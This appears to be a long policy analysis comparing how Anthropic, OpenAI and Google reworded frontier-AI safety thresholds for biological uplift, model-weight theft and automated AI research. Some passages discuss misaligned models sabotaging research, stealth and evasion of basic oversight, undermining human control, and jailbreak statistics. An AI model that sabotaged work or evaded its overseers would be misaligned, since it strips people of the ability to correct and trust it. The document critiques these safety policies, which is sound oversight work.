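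The lower threshold in version 3.1 keeps the same attackers but requires less harm, which fits Google's stated aim of spotting less extreme risks sooner. Google also requires less of a model that reaches this threshold. The model needs an assessment of the remaining risk before release, but not a safety case, the fuller written argument required at the critical level. Google defines alert thresholds only for the critical levels and recommends no particular security level for the lower one.

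### What an uplift trial can settle

An uplift trial is the most direct test of a biological threshold. Researchers randomly divide participants into two groups, give one group the model and the other only the baseline tools, and compare how well they do on a task. Each part of the threshold corresponds to a choice in the design. The participants' skill, budget and deadline represent the attacker's skill and resources, the task represents a known or novel threat, and the second group's tools represent the baseline. Participants do a harmless substitute for the real task or only write plans.

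A company that redefines its attacker therefore has to change the trial, and old results may no longer apply. A trial with science graduates gives little information about teams of PhDs. If the comparison group could use today's chatbots, the trial would understate uplift relative to 2021 or 2023. Researchers can't fully recreate the conditions of an earlier year, and Anthropic acknowledged in version 2.2 that its comparison with 2023 was "hard to make in practice".

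Version 3.3 makes the experiment harder still. Researchers could test the old wording by comparing expert teams with and without the model. To test whether a model can stand in for a specialist, they would also need a group with a specialist and no model, to see whether the group with the model does as well. If only a few hundred people in the world qualify, recruiting enough of them for a reliable result would be very difficult. Anthropic will probably have to rely more on expert judgment, which is harder for outsiders to check.

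Anthropic did not run a trial for Opus 4.8. It considered the model no more capable than Mythos Preview, so it used only automated tests and held no sessions with outside experts. The table gives some of the results.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview | Point of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| First long virology task, overall score | 0.77 | 0.81 | Notable above 0.80 |
| Second long virology task, overall score | 0.89 | 0.94 | Notable above 0.80 |
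| Virology questions with images | 0.47 | 0.574 | Experts averaged 0.221 |
| Designing biological sequences, best design | 10.06 | 11.22 | – |
| Predicting how sequences perform, all sequences | 0.786 | 0.768 | – |
| Predicting how sequences perform, top 5% | -0.029 | 0.214 | – |

The first three tests concern known threats and Anthropic's lower threshold. Both models scored more than twice the experts' average on the virology questions, and Anthropic applied its ASL-3-type protections to Opus 4.8 without trying to show that it was below that threshold. The last three rows come from one exercise relevant to novel threats, run with the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics. Dyno had given the same task to 57 people whom Anthropic describes as from the leading edge of their field in the US. The people had two to three hours, and the models had a similar limit. Opus 4.8 was slightly ahead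 of Mythos Preview in predicting all sequences but far behind on the top sequences. Anthropic says the 'top sequences' measure now distinguishes better between recent models.

These scores support the view that Opus 4.8 is generally the weaker of the two models, but they can't show whether either could replace a specialist. Anthropic calls the Dyno exercise an early indicator that is "necessary but insufficient" for designing novel sequences, and a task of a few hours is much smaller than a project that runs from design to deployment. None of the tests has a comparison group using the tools of 2023, so none measures uplift as the policy now defines it.

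If a trial finds that novices do no better with a model than with a search engine, that result supports placing the model below a novice threshold, but not removing novices from the threshold, because the next model may help them. To justify a new definition of the attacker, a company needs evidence about people and the obstacles they face, such as a finding that teams without a leading specialist keep failing at the same stage even when they have money and good equipment. No experiment can show that 2023 is a more correct baseline year than 2021, so a company should explain that choice as a matter of policy.

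### One result under every wording

In hypothetical case A, a model gives novices no measurable help. Researchers then test it with a team of recent PhDs who have a budget of several million dollars and are working on a harmless stand-in for a novel threat. The team fails with 2023 tools, even when a leading specialist advises it. It succeeds with both the model and the specialist, but fails with the model alone. Outside experts judge that the real threat could do far more damage than COVID-19.

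In case B, a different model lets the same team succeed without the specialist, but the damage would be comparable to that of COVID-19 and no worse.

| Wording | Case A: specialist still needed, greater damage | Case B: specialist replaced, less damage |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.1 and 2.2, upper | Probably crossed | Probably crossed |
| Anthropic 3.1, upper | Crossed | Not crossed |
| Anthropic 3.3 and 3.4, upper | Not crossed | Crossed |
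| OpenAI beta | Critical | At least High |
| OpenAI 2 | Critical | Critical if "highly dangerous", otherwise neither level |
| Google 1.0, expert | Crossed | Crossed |
| Google 2.0 | Not crossed, as the team is not low-resourced | Not crossed |
| Google 3.0 and 3.1, critical | Depends on "medium resourced" and the scenarios | Depends on the same terms |

Anthropic's two most recent wordings lead to opposite conclusions in both cases. Version 3.3 is therefore a change of substance, whatever Anthropic intended, under the test of whether any plausible model would move from one side of the threshold to the other. It is weaker than version 3.1 in case A but stricter in case B. Which case is more likely depends on how models improve. If they become strong assistants to experts well before they can replace the best experts, models like the one in case A will come first, and the new wording will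 delay the finding that a model has crossed the threshold.

OpenAI's classification changes if the novel threat is weaker. Suppose the team in case A produces something new that would do real harm but is much less dangerous than the most dangerous agents. The model is High under the beta but reaches neither biological threshold under version 2, because novices gain nothing from it and the experts' threat isn't dangerous enough.

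## Judging which thieves of model weights a policy counts

A security standard also defines which thieves of model weights it is meant to stop, and a company can change that definition without changing any capability threshold. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it stopped requiring its ASL-3 security to withstand employees who have access to the systems that process its weights. Google widened its list of thieves in April 2026. Neither company cited a test or an incident in its change log.

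### What a thief gets

Classifiers, monitoring and account bans work only on systems the developer controls, so a thief who copies the weights to other machines escapes them. The model's trained tendency to refuse is stored in the weights, but more training can remove it. Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote to version 2.2 of its policy that its safeguards might not pass their own tests if the weights were released.

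Stolen weights would also help someone carry out the biological threat that Anthropic has in mind, in which it expects a non-expert to need dozens of answers over weeks or months. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) points out that a thief who runs the model on outside hardware gets this kind of persistent access.

A 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at the research organization RAND proposed five security levels for model weights. Google now uses these levels, and Anthropic lists them as guidance. The report ranks attackers from opportunistic criminals to well-resourced nation-state operations and estimates which of them could carry out each of 38 kinds of attack, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a co-author's security company. Level 2 stops professional opportunists but not cybercrime syndicates or insiders, according to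 Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. A key goal of level 3 is to reduce the risk from insiders. Level 5 is meant to defend against top-priority operations by the world's most capable cyber powers (*SL5 Standard for AI Security*).

Ranking thieves by their resources works poorly for insiders. An employee with access to the weights may be harder to stop than a criminal gang, even without money or hacking skills.

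### What Anthropic's footnote changed

The ASL-3 Security Standard requires Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Version 2.2 divides the attackers as follows.

| Anthropic must withstand | Anthropic need not withstand |
|---|---|
| Hacktivists, criminal hackers, organized cybercrime and terrorist organizations | State programs that specifically target Anthropic |
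| Corporate espionage teams | About ten non-state groups with state-level resources |
| State programs using broad, untargeted techniques | State-compromised insiders (before version 2.2, only "highly sophisticated" ones) |
| "Basic" insiders | "Sophisticated" insiders (new in version 2.2) |

A sophisticated insider is anyone who has persistent access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. Every other employee is a basic insider, however skilled. A new engineer who is allowed to request access therefore counts as sophisticated. Anthropic must stop basic insiders, who would first have to break into these systems, but is not required to stop sophisticated insiders, who already have a legitimate way in.

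### Eight days before Claude Opus 4

Version 2.2 took effect on May 14, 2025. On May 22, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3. Anthropic had not determined that the model needed ASL-3 but could not rule it out, and its policy treats such a model as if it had crossed the threshold. The new footnote therefore helped define the security Anthropic needed in place for the release.

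The next day, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt accused Anthropic of "quietly lowering the bar at the last minute" to meet its own requirements (*Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes*, 2025). He suspected that the company's security met the new standard but not the old one. He also gave possible innocent explanations, such as temporary measures that met the old standard but cost too much to keep up. He thought the stakes for Opus 4 were fairly low, and he credited Anthropic for publishing and explaining its changes.

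Anthropic's published descriptions of its security fit either account. Its updates page still lists non-binding plans from October 2024 that included an insider threat program and exercises simulating an insider attack. At launch, Anthropic had more than 100 new controls. One of them gives employees who need the weights only temporary access, and requires them to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. This would hinder an insider acting alone, so Anthropic's actual security may have been stronger than its policy required.

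Other controls were less mature. Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, so that it can catch a thief before files that large have been copied out. It called these limits "preliminary" and said it was still reducing exceptions and bypasses to its controls. In its launch announcement, Anthropic promised to keep improving its "mitigations against more sophisticated insider threats", but did not mention that it had just removed sophisticated insiders from the standard.

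Anthropic could have dealt with Greenblatt's suspicion by adding a sentence to the log stating whether its security met the old standard on the day before the change. It did not address this in the log or the launch announcement.

### The argument in four premises

Anthropic argued in the log that the capabilities and threat models behind ASL-3 "do not warrant protection against either group" of insiders. The entry is rated "reason only" because it contains no evidence for its four premises, all of which are factual claims or estimates.

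| Premise | Evidence that would support it | What Anthropic published around the launch |
|---|---|---|
| The biological threat involves large numbers of people with an unguarded model | An account of how the risk grows with the number of users | The names of some experts it consulted, but not the detailed threat models |
| A universal jailbreak is more likely than theft to give them access | Estimates of how often each would happen | Tests and a forecast for jailbreaks, but no figure for theft |
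| The few employees able to steal a model don't significantly affect the risk | How many there are, and what one of them could cause | No number |
| The AI research threat generally doesn't depend on theft | An analysis of what a thief could do with such a model | No such analysis |

The first premise is plausible because the more people have an unguarded model, the more likely one of them will be willing and able to use it to make a weapon. Anthropic developed its threat models with specialists from Deloitte and SecureBio, among others, but keeps the details internal for fear of encouraging misuse.

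Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), published at the launch, supports the second premise for models without the new classifiers. Anthropic wrote that almost anyone could easily use universal jailbreaks when it first set the standard. But the report also shows how much harder the classifiers made jailbreaking. In a public challenge against an earlier version of them, 339 people got past the classifiers on the first question, but only four got answers to all eight, taking an estimated 50 hours on average.

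Anthropic expected effective, publicly known jailbreaks to be available on at most 10% to 20% of days. It wrote in its February 2026 Risk Report that it had not learned of any since May 2025, but that fixing the ones it found privately had taken longer than it hoped.

This success weakens the second premise, because theft accounts for a larger share of the remaining risk as jailbreaks become rarer. The premise was strongest for models without ASL-3 protections, but models that cross the biological threshold must have both the security standard and the safeguards against jailbreaks. A jailbreak may still be the more likely route, but a forecast for jailbreaks alone isn't enough to tell.

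The fourth premise concerns models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. The company argued that the danger from such models is that they might sabotage its work from within. But the two main requirements for these models in version 2.2 are the ASL-3 Security Standard, which is meant to prevent theft, and a written case that Anthropic has dealt with the risks from models pursuing misaligned goals. Version 2.2 does not require the deployment standard. If theft hardly matters at this threshold, it is odd that a standard against theft is a main requirement.

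Google takes the opposite view, though its threshold is somewhat more advanced and covers models that have substantially accelerated AI development. It warns that anyone with unrestricted access to such a model could use it to build more powerful ones, and recommends level 3 security. Greenblatt made a similar objection to Anthropic's premise and added that ASL-3 security has to be good enough for every model up to the next threshold, where AI progress would accelerate dramatically. The premise made no practical difference to Opus 4, because Anthropic applied ASL-3 to that model over biological risk.

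### Who counts as an insider

The third premise depends on the size of the excluded group, which became the subject of a public argument in November 2025. Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, inferred from where Claude is available that its weights are in data centers owned by Amazon, Google and, under a partnership announced that day, Microsoft. The list of attackers that Anthropic must withstand includes corporate espionage teams. Habryka argued that such a team inside one of these companies, with an executive's backing, could get physical access to the machines and extract the weights.

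Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that ASL-3 protections cover all cloud environments, and later pointed to the May 14 update. Holden Karnofsky, also at Anthropic, replied that the update put Habryka's scenario out of scope. He took "insider" to include people outside the company with authorized access, citing a US cybersecurity agency's definition. He also defended the exclusion, arguing that the main concern at this level of capability is individuals and small terrorist groups, and that security that stops most opportunistic attackers is enough to contain the risk.

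Habryka answered that people he had asked expected the exclusion to cover 50 to 100 people, while Karnofsky's definition would cover 2,000 to 3,000. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorized access to the weights. Habryka replied that the footnote refers to access to "systems that process model weights", a broader category.

The policy's wording supports Habryka's reading. Anthropic attached the footnote to the words "internal employees", and a separate rule requires it to document how models in a partner's environment will meet the standard. In the log, Anthropic also mentions only a "relatively small number of employees". If the exclusion also covers cloud companies' staff, Anthropic has given a reason for only part of it. Karnofsky was not persuaded that his reading was the unusual one, but said he would push for a clarification or revision in the next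 version.

### One thief and a public leak

Counting thieves makes sense if each keeps the model private. A few dozen more people with a model without safeguards would then add little risk, since hardly any would want to build a biological weapon. But a thief who posts the weights online gives access to everyone who can run them, which is the danger described in the first premise. In that case, the number of potential thieves matters because it affects the chance that at least one leaks the model.

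Suppose that 1,000 people count as sophisticated insiders and that each has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of stealing and publishing the weights. The chance of a leak within a year is then about 1%. With 100 such people, it is about 0.1%. These figures are invented, but they show why "relatively small" isn't enough to decide whether the risk is acceptable. A 1% chance might be acceptable for a minor harm and unacceptable for one that could kill thousands of people.

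A leak would also be more useful than a jailbreak to the attacker Anthropic describes. In Anthropic's tests, most jailbreaks drew less detailed answers than an unguarded model gave. Anthropic could also respond to a jailbreak with a new classifier, which it could train in under an hour and might need days to test and deploy, but it could not patch a leaked copy of the model. An attacker who needs help for months could use a leaked model every day, but would get little from a jailbreak that works one day in ten.

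In its report on deployment safeguards, Anthropic considered the possibility that an attacker steals the weights and makes an unguarded version "relatively widely available". It called this unlikely because theft is difficult and the thief would have to spread the model without Anthropic noticing and shutting it down.

The first reason, that theft is difficult, doesn't work for insiders. Anthropic says theft is difficult because of its controls under the ASL-3 Security Standard, but the standard no longer requires those controls to stop the people with the best access. In the February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic repeated its reasoning about leaks and described theft as difficult for most attackers, "excluding sophisticated insiders" and attackers with nation-state backing.

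The possibility of shutting down a leaked model is a better argument. NTIA, a US government agency that studied models with widely available weights, notes that large or heavily used models are more likely to depend on commercial data centers. This makes legal tools such as takedown requests more effective. Few people could run a frontier model on their own computers. But a takedown removes only one host's copy, and a host in a country that ignores such requests could serve many users.

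The log's argument therefore fails for a single thief who leaks the weights, but its conclusion could still be right. An employee who leaked a model would risk prosecution, and a thief who wanted money would have a reason not to make it public. To defend the exclusion on these grounds, Anthropic would need evidence about insiders' motives and about how well takedowns work, but it mentioned neither in the log.

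### Google's Security Level 2+

Google used to recommend RAND's level 2 for models that reach its misuse thresholds. Nevo criticized this because level 2 would not stop cybercrime syndicates or insiders. In version 3.1, Google raised the recommendation to "Security Level 2+", a level it added to RAND's scale to address insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. The extra measures may include dedicated insider risk teams, background checks for staff with sensitive access, tests that imitate well-resourced attackers, and a round-the-clock response team.

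| | Anthropic 2.2 | Google 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders with access to the weights | Excluded | A stated reason for the higher level |
| Reason given for biological risk | The threat needs many users, and jailbreaks are the likelier route | Defenses are hard to build, so a leak "could be highly damaging" |
| Force | Required | Recommended |
| Control against one employee acting alone | In place at launch | Listed under level 3 |

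Both companies think the people most likely to misuse a model for a biological attack would be bad at stealing its weights. Google writes that they are unlikely to pose a substantial threat of theft at the level of RAND's third class of attacker. But Google also counts the damage from a leak, after which someone other than the thief could use the model in an attack. Anthropic left this possibility out of its log.

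Google's reasons still don't explain why level 2 was no longer enough. Google made much the same point about likely attackers in version 3.0, when it recommended level 2. For cyberattacks and manipulation, it mainly explains why it didn't go higher, citing automated defenses, slower harm and the burden on innovation. Google says whom the new level should stop but not what it had learned about them since September 2025, so the grade is "reason only". *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a GovAI staff member, welcomes the change because the field increasingly recognizes insider threats as a serious risk, but it doesn't cite an incident either.

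Google's commitment is also looser than Anthropic's was. Google can accept a lower level if its security matches what other developers apply to similar models, or if it decides that the benefits of releasing the weights outweigh the risks. Its level 3 includes measures to "prevent unilateral access", which would be among the most useful against an insider. Anthropic excluded these insiders from its standard but had such a control in place, so comparing the attackers listed in the two policies is a poor way to judge which company's weights were safer.

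### What version 2.0 had already removed

In version 2.0, released in October 2024, Anthropic narrowed its lower security standard, ASL-2, by dropping a commitment to protect models against "scaled attacks" and distillation attacks. In a distillation attack, someone copies some of a model's abilities without stealing its weights, by training another model on large numbers of its answers. Anthropic explained in the log that models under ASL-2 had not reached potentially harmful thresholds.

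If true, this reason supports the change better than the reasons for version 2.2 do. A model that can't do serious harm poses little danger if stolen, however many people have a copy. Outsiders can partly check the premise against the summaries of test results that Anthropic publishes with its models. The entry is still rated "reason only" because it cites no test results. It also gives no separate reason for dropping scaled attacks, and its heading calls the whole change a clarification.

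Anthropic added that distillation "remains a concern for more capable models". But the ASL-3 Security Standard in version 2.2, which applies to those models, covers only the theft of weights and doesn't mention distillation.

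## Judging a redefined threshold for autonomy and automated AI research

Biological thresholds and security standards concern what people might do with a model. Developers also set thresholds for what a model might do with little human help, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all changed these thresholds. In 2023, a central worry was that a model might copy itself to other computers and keep itself running. By 2026, their thresholds focused on models that could speed up AI research so much that nobody could keep up with the risks.

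### From self-copying to AI research

Anthropic's original 2023 policy made "autonomous replication and adaptation" a trigger for stronger safeguards. The term describes a model that can copy itself and acquire the resources to keep running without human help. Version 2.0, released in October 2024, turned the trigger into a "checkpoint". When a model reaches it, Anthropic tests the model further and prepares stronger safeguards sooner, but doesn't automatically have to apply them. According to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a post about the new version, a model reaches the checkpoint if it can do a wide range of advanced software engineering tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours.

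In the log, Anthropic called the old trigger "an attempt to establish some threshold" while it developed a better sense of the threats. It no longer believed that these abilities, at the levels it had first considered, required ASL-3. By this account the old threshold was a placeholder, which is a good reason to replace it. But Anthropic cited no test or analysis that had changed its mind, so the entry is rated "reason only".

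In the same version, Anthropic added a threshold for models that can significantly advance AI development. It argued that such models could cause advances too rapid and unpredictable for the company to evaluate, and might be an early sign of models that can automate research in other fields.

It is hard to tell how close any model was to the old trigger in 2024, because Anthropic's statement that its ASL-2 models had not reached potentially harmful thresholds refers to the new thresholds. Anthropic also stopped specifying its tests in advance, because fixed tests might miss emerging risks or be too cautious. It dropped its requirement for a sixfold buffer below each threshold, because the science of evaluation was too immature to support a precise figure. Both reasons are sensible, but the changes left outsiders without a fixed score to check the next time Anthropic moved a threshold.

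### One threshold becomes two

Version 2.0's threshold for AI research covered both fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic and dramatically accelerating AI progress. In version 2.1, Anthropic split them into separate thresholds, AI R&D-4 and AI R&D-5.

The split kept both abilities in the policy but lowered the security Anthropic expected to need for a model that could replace junior researchers without dramatically accelerating progress. Anthropic had previously expected to need security stronger than ASL-3 for either ability, and especially for dramatic acceleration. After the split, it expected to need this only for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic didn't explain the reason for this change in the log.

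Anthropic also promised in version 2.1 to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Readers have less reason to suspect a revision if the company said in advance what would prompt it. Anthropic had announced no such prompt for the two rewordings of 2026, and in the log it attributes both to further discussion.

### What "double the rate of progress" means

Since version 3.1, Anthropic's test for dramatic acceleration has depended on the phrase "double the rate of progress". Anthropic defines this as making two years' worth of progress, at the baseline rate, in one year, and gives an example in a footnote. Suppose that each year developers use three times as much computing power and better algorithms make that power three times as effective. The result is a ninefold "effective scaleup" each year, or 81-fold (9 × 9) over two years. Doubling the rate would therefore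 mean an 81-fold scaleup in one year.

An 18-fold yearly scaleup would fall well short of the threshold, even though 18 is twice the baseline of 9. Scaleups multiply from year to year, so the rate of progress is proportional to the logarithm of the yearly figure. An 18-fold scaleup is therefore only log 18 / log 9, or about 1.3, times the baseline rate.

Doubling the rate squares the yearly figure, so the threshold depends heavily on the baseline. The post on version 2.0 gives a baseline of 35-fold a year, and two years at that rate come to about 1,200-fold. The ninefold baseline is only an illustration, but a reader who mistook it for an estimate would think Anthropic had made the threshold far easier to reach.

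Anthropic warns in the same footnote that doubling progress is not the same as doubling researchers' productivity, as its own figures show. If computing power still grows threefold, an 81-fold scaleup requires a 27-fold gain from algorithms. Since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, algorithms would have to improve at three times their old rate.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) extends this kind of calculation to labor. Research on algorithms needs computing power for experiments as well as people. In a simple model where the two matter equally, tripling the speed of research with the same computing power takes nine times as much labor. Cotra, who works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates that doubling overall progress would take four to nine times the labor at first and might take about ten times after several months, because each improvement is harder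 to find than the last. A company's researchers could therefore become several times as productive without crossing the threshold.

### Three wordings in five months

In February 2026, as part of a full rewrite, Anthropic dropped the threshold for entry-level research work and kept a test for dramatic acceleration. It then reworded that test twice.

| Part of the test | 3.0 (February) | 3.1 (April) | 3.4 (July) |
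|---|---|---|---|
| Full automation | – | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers, within a factor of five of the cost | Same |
| Or acceleration | A model could fit two years of progress into one | Anthropic observes or expects double the rate of progress | Same |
| Baseline | Progress from 2018 to 2024 | The rate expected without significant help from AI | That rate, and also the fastest extended rate observed without such help |
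| Cause | – | Plausibly due in large part to automated research | Same |
| Outlook | – | The trend "could lead to" more acceleration | The trend "seems likely to lead to" more acceleration |

In version 3.1, Anthropic replaced a fixed period, 2018 to 2024, with an estimate of how fast progress would have been without AI. The new test is harder to meet if progress without AI would now be faster than it was in that period, and easier if it would be slower. Anthropic wrote in the log that it wanted the test to "better reflect our underlying intent", but it gave nothing to support this reason.

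Version 3.4 makes the acceleration test harder to meet. It keeps the comparison from version 3.1 and adds a second one, with the fastest pace sustained over at least three model generations, so any rate of progress that meets the new test would also have met the old one. Anthropic explains the added comparison in the log, but explains the change from "could" to "seems likely" only indirectly.

### When AI only keeps progress steady

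The two wordings differ most clearly when overall progress is flat but would have been far slower without AI. Suppose that before AI contributed much to research, effective scaleup was ninefold a year. New ideas then become harder to find, so human researchers alone would manage only threefold a year, but with AI they still reach ninefold. A ninefold gain would take two years at the threefold rate, so AI has doubled the rate of progress compared with what it would have been, although a chart of overall progress would show no change in the rate.

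Under version 3.1, this case would cross the threshold as long as the trend could lead to more acceleration. In the log for version 3.4, Anthropic writes that the case would not cross it. The company argues that the slowdown from other causes might continue to offset the speedup from AI, which would be a strong reason to expect steady progress. It wants the threshold to capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI improves AI at a growing pace. If progress is steady, the company and the rest of society have as much time to adapt as before. Past progress is also easier to measure than the progress that would have occurred without AI.

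But the two effects may not stay in balance. Suppose new data centers open the following year and research without AI would again produce a ninefold scaleup. If AI still doubles the rate, the scaleup jumps to 81-fold, which the earlier trend would not have predicted. Anthropic's plans for this threshold include keeping logs of all critical AI development and running unusually ambitious security projects, both of which take time. A flat trend can also hide how much research AI is doing, and a misaligned model that does more of the research has more chances to sabotage it.

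The policy partly answers these objections. Anthropic counts acceleration it expects as well as acceleration it observes, so it could act on a forecast before progress sped up. Models that could replace all its researchers would cross the threshold under the full automation test, even if progress were not accelerating. A separate threshold covers sabotage by misaligned models. Still, AI could do a very large share of the research before it could replace every researcher, and during that period Anthropic would have to rely on its forecast.

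Much depends on whether the loop in which AI improves AI would keep speeding up progress if computing power stayed the same, which Davidson (2026) calls the key question in *Updates from METR report*. If the loop is weak, flat progress is a good reason not to count the threshold as crossed, but if it is strong, flat progress is probably temporary, and version 3.1 would have given an earlier warning. Anthropic does not estimate the loop's strength in the log, so the entry is rated "reason only". The entry does name the case that the new wording excludes, which makes the change much easier to judge.

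### How close Anthropic's models were

Anthropic may have dropped AI R&D-4, its threshold for entry-level research, just as a model was approaching it. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0*, an online lesson, quotes the company as writing that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold but that "confidently ruling this out is becoming difficult." The lesson is a weak source, and it treats AI R&D-4 as part of version 3.0 of the policy, whose table of thresholds doesn't include it. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR's criticism of the argument doesn't show that the model had crossed a threshold.

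A month before version 3.4, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. METR judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but found that these tasks could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities.

Anthropic published its August *Risk Report* (2026) five weeks after version 3.4 took effect. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that, according to Anthropic, AI was speeding up the company's research significantly but probably not yet doubling its speed. That is close to the comparison in version 3.1, so by Anthropic's account its models had not crossed the threshold under the old wording either. The *Risk Report* also has a section on the updated threshold, so its readers would learn of the change. But *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog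 post, notes that Anthropic was less confident than before in its "low" risk rating. Its best task-based tests had become so easy that they no longer distinguished between strong models.

METR saw a private version of Anthropic's Risk Report and other internal data. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low as of July 15, one week after version 3.4 took effect. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed what it called the company's "early warning threshold".

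Anthropic's assessments changed within a month. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, Anthropic wrote that the model was well below the company's human researchers and that its effect on research was in line with current trends. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times in the system card for Opus 5.5 later that month.

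METR then estimated that capabilities were advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. It thought AI probably caused most of the acceleration. Outsiders can't fully check these conclusions, because in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Cotra, who did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold in version 3.4.

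On November 9, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, it stated in a stock market filing that the company had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company as basing this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Zinner argues that both statements can be true, because the card is about a single model and the filing is about where research is heading. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) objects to the card's conclusion, citing METR's estimate.

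The structure of the test helps explain the disagreement. Evaluators can assess whether a particular model could fully automate AI research, and METR (2026) thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could. But acceleration concerns the company's progress as a whole, which makes it awkward to judge in a system card for one model.

The July rewording delayed the finding by four months at most. Whether it caused any delay depends on how fast progress would have been without AI, which outsiders don't know. Suppose progress in September was 1.5 times the old rate. If progress without AI would have stayed at the old rate, Anthropic would not have crossed the threshold under either wording. If it would have slowed to three quarters of the old rate, then AI doubled the pace, and Anthropic would have crossed the threshold under version 3.1 but not under version 3.4.

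### OpenAI splits Model Autonomy

OpenAI prioritized the risk of automated AI research over that of self-copying six months after Anthropic did. Its beta framework had a Tracked Category called Model Autonomy. In version 2, published in April 2025, OpenAI made AI Self-improvement a Tracked Category and moved both Long-range Autonomy and Autonomous Replication and Adaptation to its Research Categories.

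OpenAI explained the split in the box on category changes, writing that self-improvement poses a distinct risk of a "hard-to-track rapid acceleration in AI capabilities" and requires different tests. It described this risk as plausible, net new and potentially irremediable, which are three of its five criteria for tracking. It stopped tracking the other two abilities because it considered their threat models too immature. This is a better explanation than the one for dropping persuasion, because readers can tell what would bring the categories back. But OpenAI didn't explain why it had tracked self-copying since 2023 if the threat model was immature, and it cited no findings, so the grade is "reason only".

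A model reaches the High threshold for self-improvement if it helps OpenAI's researchers, compared with how they worked in 2024, as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. OpenAI must then meet its High security standard. The Critical threshold has two tests. One is a superhuman research-scientist agent. The other is an improvement as large as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3 in one fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months.

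The flat-progress case would probably reach High, which is based on how much a model helps researchers, not on the overall pace of progress. It would not meet the speed test for Critical, which is much more demanding than Anthropic's. If the baseline is a ninefold scaleup per year, the fivefold rate of progress in the Critical test would mean a yearly scaleup of about 59,000-fold, compared with 81-fold for the doubled rate in Anthropic's test.

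In version 2, OpenAI wrote that it had no models at a Critical level and that its models' limitations had so far made them safe to deploy in the areas it tracked. It didn't say how close they were to the beta's autonomy levels. The split matters most for a model that can copy itself but can't speed up research. Before April 2025, OpenAI would have assessed such a model under a tracked category, but no Tracked Category now covers self-copying by itself.

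### Google merges misalignment with AI research

Google used to treat misalignment as a separate, exploratory category. In version 3.1, it combined misalignment with machine-learning research and set a lower threshold called "Stealth and Situational Awareness". Situational awareness is a model's ability to find and use relevant facts about its deployment, and stealth is its ability to get around basic oversight. A model reaches the threshold when Google can no longer rule out that these abilities would let the model significantly undermine human control without more safeguards.

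Google must then periodically assess the risk, including from high-risk uses inside the company. If the risk is unacceptable, it adds safeguards, such as monitoring the model's written reasoning. It can accept the risk without adding safeguards if it thinks the model is very unlikely to have dangerous tendencies.

Two critical levels for AI research are above this threshold. A model reaches the acceleration level when its use has made AI progress substantially faster than "historical rates". It reaches the automation level when it can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost. The flat-progress case would not reach the acceleration level. Google doesn't specify how large a speedup counts as substantial.

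Google gives no reason for the merger in its log. In the body of the framework, it writes that misalignment risks may begin at the stealth threshold and may become severe at the research levels. This explains how the thresholds relate, but not why severe misalignment risk should depend on a model's ability to do AI research.

The redefined threshold is weakest for a model that could undermine human control even under monitoring but is poor at AI research. Google removed its old level for such models, so they would reach only the lower threshold, which doesn't require a safety case. Google defines that threshold as covering harm that is significant but not severe, which poorly describes a model that people can't control. Google doesn't report in either the log or the framework how far any of its models is from the old levels, so the change gets the lowest grade for evidence.

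### Telling a clarification from a moved goalpost

By version 3.4, Anthropic had renamed its "high-stakes sabotage opportunities" threshold "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings", but kept the definition word for word. This counts as a clarification because the same models would meet the threshold under either wording.

People who say a company moved the goalposts usually mean that it loosened a threshold because a model was about to cross it. Outsiders can't observe that motive, but they can check the circumstances of the revision.

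1. Find a model or a pace of progress that crosses the threshold under one wording only. Look for cases in both directions.
2. Find the company's last assessment before the edit, and see how close its most capable model was to the old threshold.
3. List the duties that no longer apply to that model.
4. Check whether the company disclosed the case and assessed its current models under both wordings.

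A revision deserves the most suspicion when it loosens a threshold that a model was close to reaching, an important duty lapses, and the company mentions none of this.

| Change | Case that changes sides | Was a model close? | Did the company disclose the case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0, checkpoint | A model that can copy itself but not advance AI research | Not stated | Yes |
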